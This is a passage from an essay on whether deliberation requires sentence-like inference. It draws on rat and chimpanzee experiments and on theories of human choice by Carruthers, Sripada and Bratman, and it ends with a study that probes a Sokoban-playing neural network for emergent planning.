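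He does need to represent that connection as holding in the world, whether or not he has acted on it before. A causal graph could do this. It has a point for each event, an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a probability for each effect given its causes. The graph can include events that the animal has only watched, as well as its own actions.

Rules for working with a graph can also be sound, meaning that they reliably lead from truths to truths, just as rules for working with sentences can. A language also needs rules that are not written as sentences. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that someone who insisted on adding every rule of inference as a further premise would never reach a conclusion.

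The remaining difficulty is that the coconut being on the dock is at first only a possibility, which in English we would express with a word like "might". An animal could do without such a word if it had a third attitude besides believing and desiring, in which it *entertained* a state of affairs. It would imagine the coconut on the dock, while still believing it was under the tree, and work out what would follow if it were on the dock.

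*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) provides some evidence that apes can keep an alternative possibility in mind. Chimpanzees chose one of two cups that might contain food, and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went. A chimpanzee might do this because it thinks "the food might be in the other cup", or merely because it is less confident in its choice, without representing the alternative.

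According to this reply to Papineau, deliberation requires inference but not language. The same parts of a causal graph can be used in many pieces of reasoning, and each arrow can be right or wrong. An animal that used such a graph to find a new means to an end would be doing more than the precursor view requires, though it might still lack the sentence-like thoughts that Broome describes.

### A tone that the rat made itself

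When a doorbell rings, you expect a visitor, unless you have just pressed the bell yourself. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) uses this comparison to explain an experiment often cited as evidence that rats have causal graphs.

The experiment is from *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006). For six days, rats saw a light that was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by sugar solution. They also heard a second sound, a noise, that always came with sugar solution. (Some rats heard a click instead of seeing the light, and for some the tone and noise swapped roles.) The experimenters then put a lever into the chamber for the first time. For some rats, pressing the lever produced the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in the next chamber that heard the tone at the same moments, regardless of what the partner did. The experimenters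 counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder.

Suppose the rats had learned a graph in which the light causes both the tone and the food. A rat that hears the tone can reason back to the light and forward to the food:

$$P(\text{food}\mid \text{tone}) = \sum_{l} P(\text{food}\mid l)\,P(l\mid \text{tone})$$

Here $l$ ranges over the light's having come on and its not having come on. A rat that makes the tone itself has no reason to suppose that there was a light:

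$$P(\text{food}\mid do(\text{tone})) = \sum_{l} P(\text{food}\mid l)\,P(l)$$

The notation $do(\text{tone})$ means that the rat's own action produced the tone. Suppose the light comes on in one ten-second period out of twenty, always causes both the tone and food, and is their only natural cause. Food is then certain when the rat merely hears the tone, but the chance of food is still 5 per cent when the rat produces the tone itself. A rat that had only learned to associate the tone with food should check the feeder equally often in both cases.

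The rats poked less after tones they had made than after tones they had only heard. For the noise, which they had heard together with food, it made no difference whether they had produced it. These results come from 23 of the original 32 rats, because Blaisdell and colleagues excluded five that had learned poorly and lost the data from four to equipment failure.

Two findings count against the explanation that the rats weren't reasoning and that pressing the lever simply kept their noses out of the feeder. Rats that made the noise also had to press the lever, yet they poked their noses into the feeder as much as their partners did. Rats that made the tone pressed the lever an average of 21 times, which was not significantly more than the average of 19 for rats that only heard it.

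A second experiment, with 40 rats, reversed the order of events for half of them, so that the tone came before the light. These rats later learned that food followed the light. If they took the tone to cause the light and the light to cause the food, they should have expected food just as much after a tone they made themselves as after any other. From 10 to 20 seconds after the tone, when their food would have been due, they poked about equally whether or not they had made the tone. Rats trained with the light before the tone poked less in this period if they had made the tone.

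Oddly, that difference appeared when the food should already have come and gone, since tone and food both directly followed the light in the light-first training. During the tone itself, rats that had pressed the lever poked less on average, and the reduction didn't depend reliably on their training. Interference from the lever could explain this, but a programming error lost the lever-press counts that might have settled the question.

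Dwyer and colleagues later replicated the main result and found that rats pressed the lever much more around tones they produced themselves. They concluded that the rats were simply occupied. Bowers and Timberlake tested another twenty rats, recording their contact with the lever and feeder and their movement around the chamber every tenth of a second. They also replicated the effect, but the additional behaviours fitted neither the causal-graph account nor the interference account. Bowers and Timberlake think that a hungry rat grabs the lever when its urge to feed peaks, so it is in a different state when it hears a tone it caused than when it hears one that comes at random.

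Bowers and Timberlake still accept that the rats behaved as the mathematics predicts, but they think the graph describes what the behaviour achieves and may correspond to nothing in the rat. The training is also a problem for the causal reading, because no rat ever got both a tone and food after the same light. Taken at face value, this means that the light brings either a tone or food, so a rat that hears the tone should expect no food. The rats must have combined the link from light to tone with the link from light to food anyway, and it isn't obvious why a careful causal reasoner would do that.

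Even if the causal reading is correct, these rats only changed what they expected and didn't use the graph to choose a means. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, gives more weight to an experiment by Polack and colleagues that comes closer to a choice. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for water, then learned that pressing also produced a tone. After the lever was removed, some of them learned that a shock followed the tone. When the lever returned, these rats pressed it less.

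Blaisdell argues that the rats must have taken the tone to *cause* the shock, since there is no point in avoiding something that merely predicts one. But a rat that expects a tone after a press, and a shock after a tone, might avoid pressing without distinguishing causes from predictors. The result is still good evidence that rats can combine a link they learned by acting with one they learned by watching, as a forward search would.

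### Reasons that work in only one setting

Hurley's islands of practical rationality would not meet Papineau's requirement. She instead requires that an animal can use different means to the same end, and the same means to different ends. In her hypothetical example, a monkey sees that A dominates B and B dominates C, concludes that A dominates C, and uses this conclusion in various ways when dealing with them. The same monkey cannot use the same kind of information to work out which of three trees has the most fruit.

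One of Hurley's real examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee that Sarah Boysen studied. Boysen offered Sheba two dishes of sweets, one fuller than the other. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other dish. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, and so kept getting fewer sweets. Boysen then replaced the sweets in the dishes with numerals from 1 to 4, which Sheba already knew how to use. Without further training, Sheba began to point to the smaller numeral, which got her the larger number of sweets. When Boysen put real sweets in the dishes again, Sheba went back to pointing to the fuller one.

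Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she didn't have when she faced the sweets. But perhaps she had the reason all along and couldn't stop herself from pointing at the larger treat. Young children behave similarly in a game where pointing to a box of chocolate means losing the chocolate. Hala and Russell found that three-year-olds did better when they could use an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, though not from the first trial.

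In a later experiment, Boysen and colleagues gave five chimpanzees mixed pairs, with sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. Hurley argues that if self-control were the problem, sweets beside a numeral should be especially hard to resist. But three of the chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two scored at chance, one because it favoured sweets and the other because it favoured numerals.

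The mixed pairs count against a simple failure of self-control in those three animals. But Sheba succeeded with numerals without further training, so she had presumably learned the rule while she was failing with sweets. Her knowledge of the rule carried over from sweets to numerals, although it guided her pointing only with numerals. Her case is therefore a doubtful example of a reason that doesn't generalise.

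An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting a chimpanzee watch sweets go into both dishes and then covering the dishes. The chimpanzee would then choose without seeing either sweets or symbols. Success would suggest that the sight of the sweets had been the problem, while failure would support Hurley's view that the chimpanzee needs the symbols.

Chimpanzees' use of information about what others have seen may be a better example. In early experiments that Hurley describes, low-ranking chimpanzees more often went for hidden food when a dominant rival had not seen someone hide it. But they failed when a helpful human watched someone hide food in a box, did not see the boxes being switched, and then indicated the wrong one. The chimpanzees followed the human's advice, although they had seen the switch. Hurley speculates that they can take account of what others know when competing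 for food but not when cooperating over it.

Even if this is right, a low-ranking chimpanzee in the competitive setting has more than one piece of food it could go for, and its choice depends on the likely outcome of each option. This meets the precursor view's standard for deliberation. Being unable to use the same information in a cooperative game doesn't change how the chimpanzee made this choice.

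People have confined reasons too. In a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, but 90 to 95 per cent of people get this wrong. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do well with a rule of the same form if it says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. They can tell whom to check for cheating, but don't apply the same logic to letters and numbers.

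Hurley replies that humans have a general ability that they sometimes fail to use, and that we know this from their use of language. That may well be true of people in general, but it doesn't help a defender of the propositional view who thinks every act of deliberation involves inferential promiscuity. Someone who catches a cheater may have thought carefully about whom to check, and we would still think so after learning that she had failed the card task an hour earlier.

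Inferential promiscuity therefore seems too much to require. A defender could drop it and keep the rest of the propositional view, since an inference that an animal can make only among rivals is still an inference. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that thoughts are structured starts from the fact that the parts of thoughts recombine freely, so it has less force for an animal that can use its reasons in only one setting.

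Hurley also needs to explain why such an animal has reasons when a thermostat does not. A thermostat varies its output to reach a target, but nothing determines whether a given output is a mistaken way to reach one target or a correct way to reach another. She answers that an animal's control is more complex and flexible, and that its evolutionary history gives it functions that it can fail to fulfil. She admits that this is not a proof, but points out that there is also no settled account of how people can be mistaken in following a rule.

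### A rattle that turns out to be a stone

The most direct evidence about how apes handle reasons concerns reasons for belief. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) distinguish unreflective from reflective responses to evidence. Someone who remembers leaving her phone on the table, and then sees that the table is empty, responds unreflectively if she simply replaces one belief with another. A reflective thinker can also consider whether her evidence was any good. Melis and Monsó propose that the key test for animals is whether they respond to undermining defeaters, which weaken the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief.

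In 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published a study in *Science* that included such a test. According to Nautilus, they worked with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. They hid food in one of several boxes. In the first two experiments, each chimpanzee got a clue favouring one box and made a choice. It then got a clue favouring a different box and could choose again. Seeing the food was strong evidence, while hearing a rattle or finding a few crumbs was weak.

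*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a talk on this research, reports that in both experiments the 15 chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong clue did ($\chi^2$ = 14.03 and 20.52, both p < 0.001). So they were not just following the latest clue or sticking with the first. But a chimpanzee that simply trusted sight over sound could do as well without weighing the clues.

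In the third experiment, as ScienceAlert describes it, the researchers added a box with no evidence of food and then removed the box with the strongest evidence. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with weak evidence over the one with none. A chimpanzee that had simply accepted that the food was in the removed box, and discarded all other evidence, would have had to guess. The chimpanzees seem to have retained the weaker clue, as one would expect if their confidence came in degrees.

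In the fourth experiment, some chimpanzees heard the same piece of food rattle twice, and others heard a second piece drop into the box. The new sound influenced them more than the repeated one, which suggests that they didn't just count clues. But the second piece also meant more food in the box, so they may have been responding to the amount.

The fifth experiment used undermining defeaters. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes what is evidently the same design, with 22 chimpanzees. In the sound version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a fully transparent screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes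 significantly more often after the stone or the picture ($\chi^2$ = 16.27, p < 0.001), and the effect didn't differ reliably between sight and sound.

Does this take reflection, or would graded updating be enough? Suppose the food is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Food always rattles when someone shakes the box, and one box in five contains a stone that rattles too, whether or not it also contains food. Bayes' rule, written with odds, says to multiply the old odds by how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other:

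$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(B\mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid B)}$$

Box A is certain to rattle if it contains the food and has a one in five chance of rattling if it doesn't, so a rattle multiplies the odds that the food is in box A by 5. Suppose there are also crumbs near box B, which are twice as likely if the food is in box B.

| What the chimpanzee has learned | Odds of A to B |
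|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 |
| Box A rattles | 5 to 1 |
| There are crumbs near box B | 5 to 2 |
| There is a stone in box A | 1 to 2 |

A stone in box A would have rattled wherever the food was, so the rattle's factor of 5 disappears and only the crumbs remain as evidence. A leaf would leave the odds at 5 to 2 or better for box A. An updating system should therefore switch boxes after the stone and stay after the leaf, and the chimpanzees' result was in that direction.

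But this takes more than the simplest kind of updating. A system that had stored only its current odds of 5 to 2 couldn't work out how far to lower them when it saw the stone. To do that, it has to remember the rattle and represent it as something that either food or a stone could have caused. As in the doorbell example, finding one cause of a sound makes the other causes less likely.

This calculation also goes beyond the forward search that would explain a rat's choices in a maze, because it works back from a noise to its source rather than forward from an action to its results. Seed and colleagues report the same contrast in robotics. A robot that plans by running a simulation forward needs extra machinery to explain what it observes, while a robot that reasons in a language of sentences can use the same machinery to plan and explain. That gives the propositional view some support, although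 a causal graph can also be used to reason in both directions.

Jan Engelmann, who co-authored the study, told Scientific American in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. The calculation above shows that it can be explained without reflection, because the calculation represents boxes, stones and noises but never the chimpanzee's own beliefs. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, was impressed by the chimpanzees' awareness but agnostic about its content, and thought they might think mainly in pictures.

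A simpler possibility is that the chimpanzees took the stone as evidence *against* food in that box, perhaps because they expected each box to contain one thing. The leaf controls for this only in part, since a rattling box with a leaf in it must contain something else. An experimenter could test this by leaving out the crumbs and adding a third box about which the chimpanzee knows nothing. If the stone only cancels the rattle as evidence of food, the chimpanzee should find box A and the unknown box equally attractive. If it prefers the unknown box, it has treated the stone as evidence against food in box A.

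Other studies suggest that apes do keep track of where their beliefs came from. According to *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes double-check when new evidence conflicts with equally strong old evidence, and look first where they had believed the food was. But Blaisdell cites experiments in which chimpanzees, unlike children, did not look for explanations of unexpected events. The two findings are compatible, because the experimenters in Uganda showed the chimpanzees the stone, and using an explanation that someone provides is easier than searching for one.

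The chimpanzees' ability is not confined to one sense, and it may extend to evidence that others have. In another experiment, 22 chimpanzees each chose a box and then saw a competitor choose the other one. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.043).

All of these experiments were about finding food in boxes, so they don't show whether a chimpanzee can use what it learns for anything else. Some chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and an experiment with them could test this. While looking for food, a chimpanzee would learn that a certain rattle comes from a stone, and later it would hear the same rattle from a new box. If it ignored the box when it wanted fruit, but opened it when it had nuts and nothing to crack them with, it would be using the same information for two different goals.

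## How people decide

Nadia, an accountant, has job offers from a bank and a museum and must answer both by Friday. The bank pays more. The museum's work interests her more, but her salary there would come from a grant that may end next year. If a friend asked how she was deciding, Nadia would give reasons: she wants to buy a flat, the bank's salary would let her save for one, and she would soon be bored at the bank. Choices like this are the model for the propositional view. If people don't make them by inference, there is little reason to hold that a crow must make inferences in order to deliberate.

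But what Nadia tells her friend is only weak evidence of how she is deciding. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers (2025) gives the example of a tennis professional who says that he saw a serve coming to his forehand with heavy topspin and decided to drive it down the line. In fact he started his stroke before he was conscious of the ball's path. Carruthers thinks that habits, the details of skilled movement and flight from a sudden threat also fall outside the belief–desire model, although people readily give reasons for them afterwards. He accepts that decisions like Nadia's result from beliefs and desires, and disagrees with the tradition that follows Davidson mainly about what a desire is.

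### Imagining each job

When Nadia imagines a morning at the museum, brain networks that assess value respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. As Carruthers explains in *Pleasure and Desire*, this response becomes part of how she represents the job. She then imagines the bank in the same way and finds one job more pleasant to think about. In *Decision-Making and Goals* (2025), he argues that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decisions. Salary, boredom and the journey to work would all be measured in it.

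Carruthers explains desire in terms of pleasure. In his view, to desire something is to have a representation of it that includes pleasure. Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, so that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people often enjoy finishing an unpleasant task but rarely want the finishing to continue or another such task to begin.

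Carruthers concludes that desires are not propositional attitudes, because each consists partly of something that varies by amount, like the height of the liquid in a thermometer. He also thinks that a desire can be correct or incorrect, although philosophers usually say that beliefs should fit the world and desires aim to make the world fit them. In his view, pleasure represents how good something is for the creature in evolutionary terms, and it can misrepresent this. Desires also include an urge to act, which aims to change the world, but he thinks the urge affects decisions only indirectly, because resisting it can be unpleasant.

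Carruthers keeps much of the older model. He holds that people decide in light of their beliefs and desires, and that their decisions produce intentions, which are real states distinct from both. In *Belief and Knowledge*, he also keeps memories of general facts and of particular events as two kinds of belief. A person's sense of how likely an outcome is, which also comes in degrees, combines with the outcome's value to give an expected value. Suppose the museum job is worth 90 to Nadia if the grant continues and 20 if it ends, and the bank job is worth 60 either way. If she thinks the grant has an even chance of continuing, the museum job's expected value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55, so she should choose the bank.

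Nadia might instead weigh the evidence and decide that the grant will continue. Carruthers argues that the result is often an intention rather than a belief, since she has committed herself to thinking and acting as if it will. If she then values the museum job on that assumption, it is worth 90 and she takes it. So a commitment to a proposition can reverse her choice, even though she still compares her options by pleasure.

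His argument about desire therefore supports the precursor view less than it first seems to. It shows that part of a desire isn't sentence-like, but the pleasure attaches to a representation of the museum job, and much of that representation may still have the reusable parts that the propositional view requires.

### One scale for pay and interest

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, also thinks that people choose by value, but he defines value by its effect on choice and leaves open how it relates to pleasure. He calls his 2025 model of human agency valuationism. In slides on reinforcement learning and motivation, de Font Reaulx summarises it as the claim that minds have simple, non-conceptual representations of value. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada says that people plausibly have the structure of reinforcement-learning agents, with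 built-in sources of reward and learned predictions of how much reward each action will bring. Planning and deliberation would develop from this reward-learning system.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) argues that people compare options on a single scale that measures how much better one is than another, not just which is better. In brain scans, activity in two areas increases with the expected value of very different goods, including food, money and social rewards, and predicts which ones people choose. Sripada also questions whether a brain could manage so many trade-offs any other way. If it stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods, it would have to revise a great many of them whenever one good lost its appeal.

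One of several objections that Hayden and Niv (2021) raise in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* concerns learning methods called policy gradients. These methods keep a weight for each action, which determines how often the learner takes it. The weight rises for actions that lead to more reward and falls for others. A program that learned rock, paper, scissors perfectly would give each move a weight of one third. Hayden and Niv argue that such weights guide choices without representing what the actions are worth.

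Sripada replies that the total reward from each round of practice is a common currency, which the program uses when it learns but not when it chooses. This reply may save his thesis, but it makes the thesis less relevant to deliberation. A rat that presses a lever from habit has also learned from a single scale of reward, but it need not compare outcomes when it presses.

Different brain systems may also produce conflicting results that are hard to compare. Nadia may habitually go for the better-paid job, while a careful estimate favours the museum. Sripada suggests that people instead compare the systems, by how accurate, fast and effortful each has been. He cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people planned more when accuracy earned larger rewards, but only where planning made them more accurate.

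People also use shortcuts. Nadia might rule out any job more than an hour away, then any job without a pension, until only one remains. Sripada concedes that someone who does this is not choosing directly by value, although he thinks people use value to learn which shortcuts to take. The concession matters because ruling out options until one is left is what Chrysippus' dog supposedly did. Nadia could do it just by checking features against a list, and a value scale would not explain how she reached her answer.

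Sripada has a better reply to the objection that people's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose that half of the people in Nadia's position would choose the bank and half the museum. An insurance firm then offers a job much like the bank's, with slightly better pay and slightly duller work. In experiments with this structure, the option like the museum still gets about half the choices, but the option like the bank gets far fewer than before. Standard expected utility theory can't account for this, but a model of how people compare options can. The museum gains when people attend to how interesting the work is, while the bank and the insurance firm both gain when people attend to pay, so those two split the wins between them.

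Other researchers doubt that people have one scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, propose that people can compare options only with respect to particular values, which may reflect their current goals. Nadia could then compare the jobs as ways to buy a flat, or as ways to spend her days, but not simply as better or worse. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* questions whether people use the same scale for what they know from experience and what others describe to them. If Nadia has worked in a bank but only read about museums, she may have no single scale for comparing the two jobs. Sripada acknowledges that the evidence is contested.

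### Preferences before beliefs

Nadia could hardly choose between jobs without any beliefs about them. But in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, David Spurrett argues that wanting can be useful even without beliefs. He defines preferences as states that rank an animal's available actions given what it currently detects. Belief-like states store information that can guide several kinds of behaviour, even after whatever the animal detected has gone. This information is useless until something makes it affect what the animal does, while a ranking of actions can be useful without it.

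He cites model-free learning, which ranks actions without a world model, as proof that this is possible. He also argues that an animal with a separate limb for every activity would be absurdly large, so real animals use the same limbs for many activities. A dog can't walk and scratch at once, so something in its nervous system has to select one. Ranking the actions by value is an efficient way to do this. In studies of eye movements, the activity of cells that represent possible targets tracks the targets' learned value and predicts where the eyes will go.

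Spurrett claims only that preferences *could* have evolved first. His scenario also falls short of deliberation as the precursor view describes it. An animal that ranks actions by stored values alone would be like the rat that turns towards room A after finding it empty. Nadia's jobs are months away, so she must use information about things she cannot currently detect. Spurrett thinks preferences would have made such information useful once animals could store it.

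### Actions in competition

Philosophers often suppose that one system in the mind reasons with propositions and forms an intention, which then directs a second system that controls movement. Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, doubts that the intention can direct the second system. An intention to pet the dog fits countless movements, depending on the dog, and its content doesn't determine which one to make.

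In his alternative, seeing or imagining something activates representations of the actions it allows and their expected results. These represented actions compete until one crosses a threshold and the person performs it. When people have to start reaching before they know which of several targets is correct, their hands first move towards the average position of the targets, which suggests that they had prepared several reaches at once. In another study, people choosing among three foods kept looking at all of them until just before they chose, but gradually looked more at the one they would take.

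According to Burnston, propositional thoughts bias this competition without determining its result. Someone tempted by coffee can repeat "only tea after five" and so turn her attention to tea. He explains more distant choices by appeal to mental images. A person can picture oatmeal and eggs, and whichever image wins triggers a reach for the pantry or the refrigerator. Since people can also learn sequences of actions, he thinks this process could handle plans with several steps.

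Nadia's intention to work at the museum might be a sentence she can report to her friend, an image of herself in the galleries, or the state that guides her hand as she signs the contract. Each of these has some of the roles that philosophers give to intention, but none has all of them. Burnston therefore recommends that anyone who explains an action by an intention say which kind of state they mean, but he doesn't conclude that intentions are unreal.

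This pluralism is persuasive, but his evidence bears more on how people reach for things than on how they choose jobs. Nadia doesn't care whether she accepts by phone or email, so her intention can settle which job she takes without settling how her fingers move. She can picture a desk at the museum, but it isn't obvious how an image could show that the job will end if the grant does. If that sentence is enough to make her choose the bank, "bias" is a rather weak word for its effect.

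### Being told

The psychologists Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond defended a much larger role for propositions in *The propositional nature of human associative learning* (2009). They argued that people learn that one event goes with another by forming and reasoning about propositions, not by automatically strengthening a link. On their view, perception and memory may still work automatically. They based part of their case on conditioned fear, where reasoning may seem unlikely.

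In a 1937 experiment, Cook and Harris told people that an electric shock would follow a certain signal. After this instruction alone, the signal increased the electrical conductance of their skin, a common measure of fear. This response normally takes conditioning, but they had never experienced the signal and the shock together.

A 2003 study by Lovibond makes it harder to maintain that the words simply created a link between the signal and the shock. People first experienced two signals together, followed by a shock. They then learned, either from experience or from the experimenter, that one of the signals was harmless by itself. In both cases, they became more afraid of the other signal, as they would if they had reasoned that one of the two must bring the shock and it wasn't the harmless one. Updating probabilities could give the same result, as with the baboons and the cups. But people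 combined what they had experienced with what they had been told as if both were the same kind of information.

The psychologist Pierre Perruchet found an exception that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged. In his experiment, a puff of air to the eye followed a tone half the time, at random. After a run of puffs, people expected the next one less, as gamblers expect a run of luck to end, but they blinked more at the tone. Their blinking evidently didn't follow what they believed was coming. So although instruction can change some conditioned responses, not every learned response depends on a proposition.

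Nadia is more like the people in the fear experiments. An email about the grant can change how the museum job feels to her before she has spent a day there, so the pleasure Carruthers describes may depend on what she has read.

### Wanting and expecting

Some theories don't treat desire as a separate kind of state. According to predictive processing, the brain predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors, partly by acting to make its predictions come true. Junker distinguishes a version of this theory that reduces belief and desire to a single kind of state from one that keeps them separate. The first version is simpler, but Junker argues that a complete explanation of agency has to recognise the distinct roles of belief and desire.

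Nadia may want the museum job while expecting to end up at the bank. If her desire were just a prediction that she will work at the museum, it would conflict with what she expects. A defender of the view that desires are predictions could separate predictions that drive action from those that are only about what is likely, but that would reintroduce the distinction between desire and belief under new names.

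If Junker is right, theories that eliminate desire leave out something that explains action. This supports one part of the propositional view, but the precursor view also separates what an action will lead to from what the result is worth. A rat can store those as two separate numbers without either being a proposition.

### Plans that settle later choices

So far Nadia has been deciding from scratch. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people also need to settle some matters in advance, because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with others and with their own future actions. As Ally explains in *Action, Reason and Will*, Bratman's planning theory adds intentions to the belief–desire model, as parts of the plans that make this coordination possible. Once Nadia intends to start at the museum in September,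 she can look for a flat nearby without comparing the jobs again. Her intention also means she has to work out how to get there by nine each morning.

An intention also rules out options. Suppose Nadia intends to start work in September, and a friend invites her on a long trip that month. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) notes that people tend to discard options that conflict with an intention before computing their value. A mechanism that responded only to value couldn't do this, because Nadia might value the trip very highly. She has to recognise that she can't both take the trip and start work, perhaps without ever having considered the two together. This is good evidence for states whose contents combine, as the propositional view requires. Forward search could also discover the conflict by simulating the trip and its consequences, but it would then have begun to evaluate an option that the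 intention was supposed to exclude.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and switches a person's thinking from ends to means. But an agent that searches ahead with a world model evaluates an end by simulating the steps that lead to it. On this account, planning is itself deliberation, and the agent selects means and ends together. The evidence comes from multi-stage tasks like the two-step task discussed earlier.

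The criticism is right about part of what Nadia does. She probably imagined the journey to each job before choosing, and a terrible journey might have decided the matter. But she didn't choose a flat, a train and a desk lamp at the same time as the museum. Bratman can accept that people consider some means before they settle on an end, and still hold that they have other means to work out afterwards. The tasks involve a few choices in quick succession, so they are not a good test of commitments that last for months.

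*Beyond Deliberation* also proposes how such commitments could change without anyone reconsidering them. While Nadia rests, replay of past experience could lower the value she attaches to museum work. Her memory of the plan could also become more abstract, changing from a particular job to a kind of career. A similar job in another city, which the original plan excluded, would then become acceptable even if its value had stayed the same. Under this proposal, both values and plans affect choice, and deliberation starts only when the changes are large enough to make it worthwhile.

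### Where the options come from

Suppose a brain recording showed that Nadia always chose the job with the higher value at the moment of decision. It would not show how she arrived at those values. At first, the bank job was worth 60 to her and the museum job 55. On Wednesday she reads that the charity behind the museum's grant renews it for projects that meet their targets, and a future colleague mentions that this project has met them. Nadia infers that the grant will probably continue, and raises its chance from 0.5 to 0.7. The museum job is now worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, so she chooses it. Her inference changes the result, although the calculation stays the same.

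Inference can also supply options. The bank might accept someone from July to December, and the museum can wait until January. Neither employer has suggested that Nadia could do both jobs in turn, but she can infer it from the dates. This example gives the propositional view little support, because a forward search that can combine steps would find the same plan.

Reasoning from a rule is harder to explain as a comparison of values. Suppose the museum's contract excludes anyone who has worked for one of its sponsors in the past year, and Nadia remembers seeing the bank's logo on an exhibition poster. She concludes that she can't do both jobs in turn, although she has never seen the museum reject anyone. She has combined a general rule with a fact she noticed for no particular purpose. She can compare values to decide what to do next, but that comparison doesn't explain how she discovered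 that one of her options was impossible.

So the valuation theories don't refute the claim that people make inferences when they decide. But even if people do make them, that doesn't show that deliberation *requires* them. Both of Nadia's original offers came from other people. If she had instead spent a week at each workplace, she could have imagined going back to each and taken the one she liked better. She would still have considered where each option would lead and chosen one, without needing to reason from any sentences.

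## A game-playing network that learned to plan

Researchers can record only a small sample of the cells in a rat's brain, and no scan shows what Nadia infers about a museum's grant. But they can read every number inside an artificial neural network, change a few, and see what the network does next. Two teams have done this with networks that learned to play a puzzle called Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid with walls, boxes and targets, and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box in a corner is stuck, because moving it out would mean pushing from inside a wall, so the level is lost if the corner isn't a target. Pushing a box onto a target can also lose the level. For example, if the target is at the mouth of a corridor, the box may permanently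 block the player from reaching a second box at the far end.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.01 with every move. Training adjusted the network's connections in response to these rewards over 250 million moves. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a routine for trying out moves in advance. The trained network solved 97.3 per cent of the new levels in a test set.

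This is model-free learning, the kind that gives a rat stored values for its turns. But the training method doesn't determine what a network learns to compute. This network's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates all three layers three times before each move, in steps that Bush and colleagues call ticks. Earlier work had shown that networks of this design solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few moves first, which a simple table of values would not explain.

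Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. These criteria are close to what the precursor view requires.

### Arrows on the board

They guessed that the network might store its plan square by square. For each square, its memory would indicate which way a box will next leave, or that no box will leave it again. Similar entries would cover the player's own steps. To check, they trained linear probes, which are very simple programs that try to read such facts from the memory. Let $g$ be the 32 numbers for one square. For each possible answer $k$ (up, down, left, right or never), the probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$. It computes a score

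$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and gives the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights in total, a probe can hardly work out the plan by itself.

The researchers graded the probes by F1, a score that equals 1 when a probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. On the middle layer, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for pushes in each of the four directions, and 0.82 to 0.83 for the player's steps. Probes that used the same square of the board, instead of the memory, scored at most 0.31 for pushes. One square of the board contains very little information, so that comparison is too easy. When both kinds of probe could also use the eight surrounding squares, the board probes reached about 0.4 and the memory probes about 0.93.

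The network's plan seems to be more like a map with arrows drawn on it than a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". Probes with 10,240 weights predicted the player's action one to ten moves ahead only slightly better from the network's memory than from the board.

The arrows also change before the player moves. They grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once, until they meet. In one level, the first tick produced a short route that took a box down through a corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that avoided the problem. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and then one of them got a route to a different target.

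Bush and colleagues picked these striking examples as illustrations. A more systematic test used levels like the one with a target at the mouth of a corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without any extra time. To solve that many with a 10-square corridor, it had to stand still for two moves first, and with 14 squares, for three. Longer corridors should require more time if the network searches back from the far end, but not if it has a fixed reaction to the sight of a box beside a target.

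### Changing the plan

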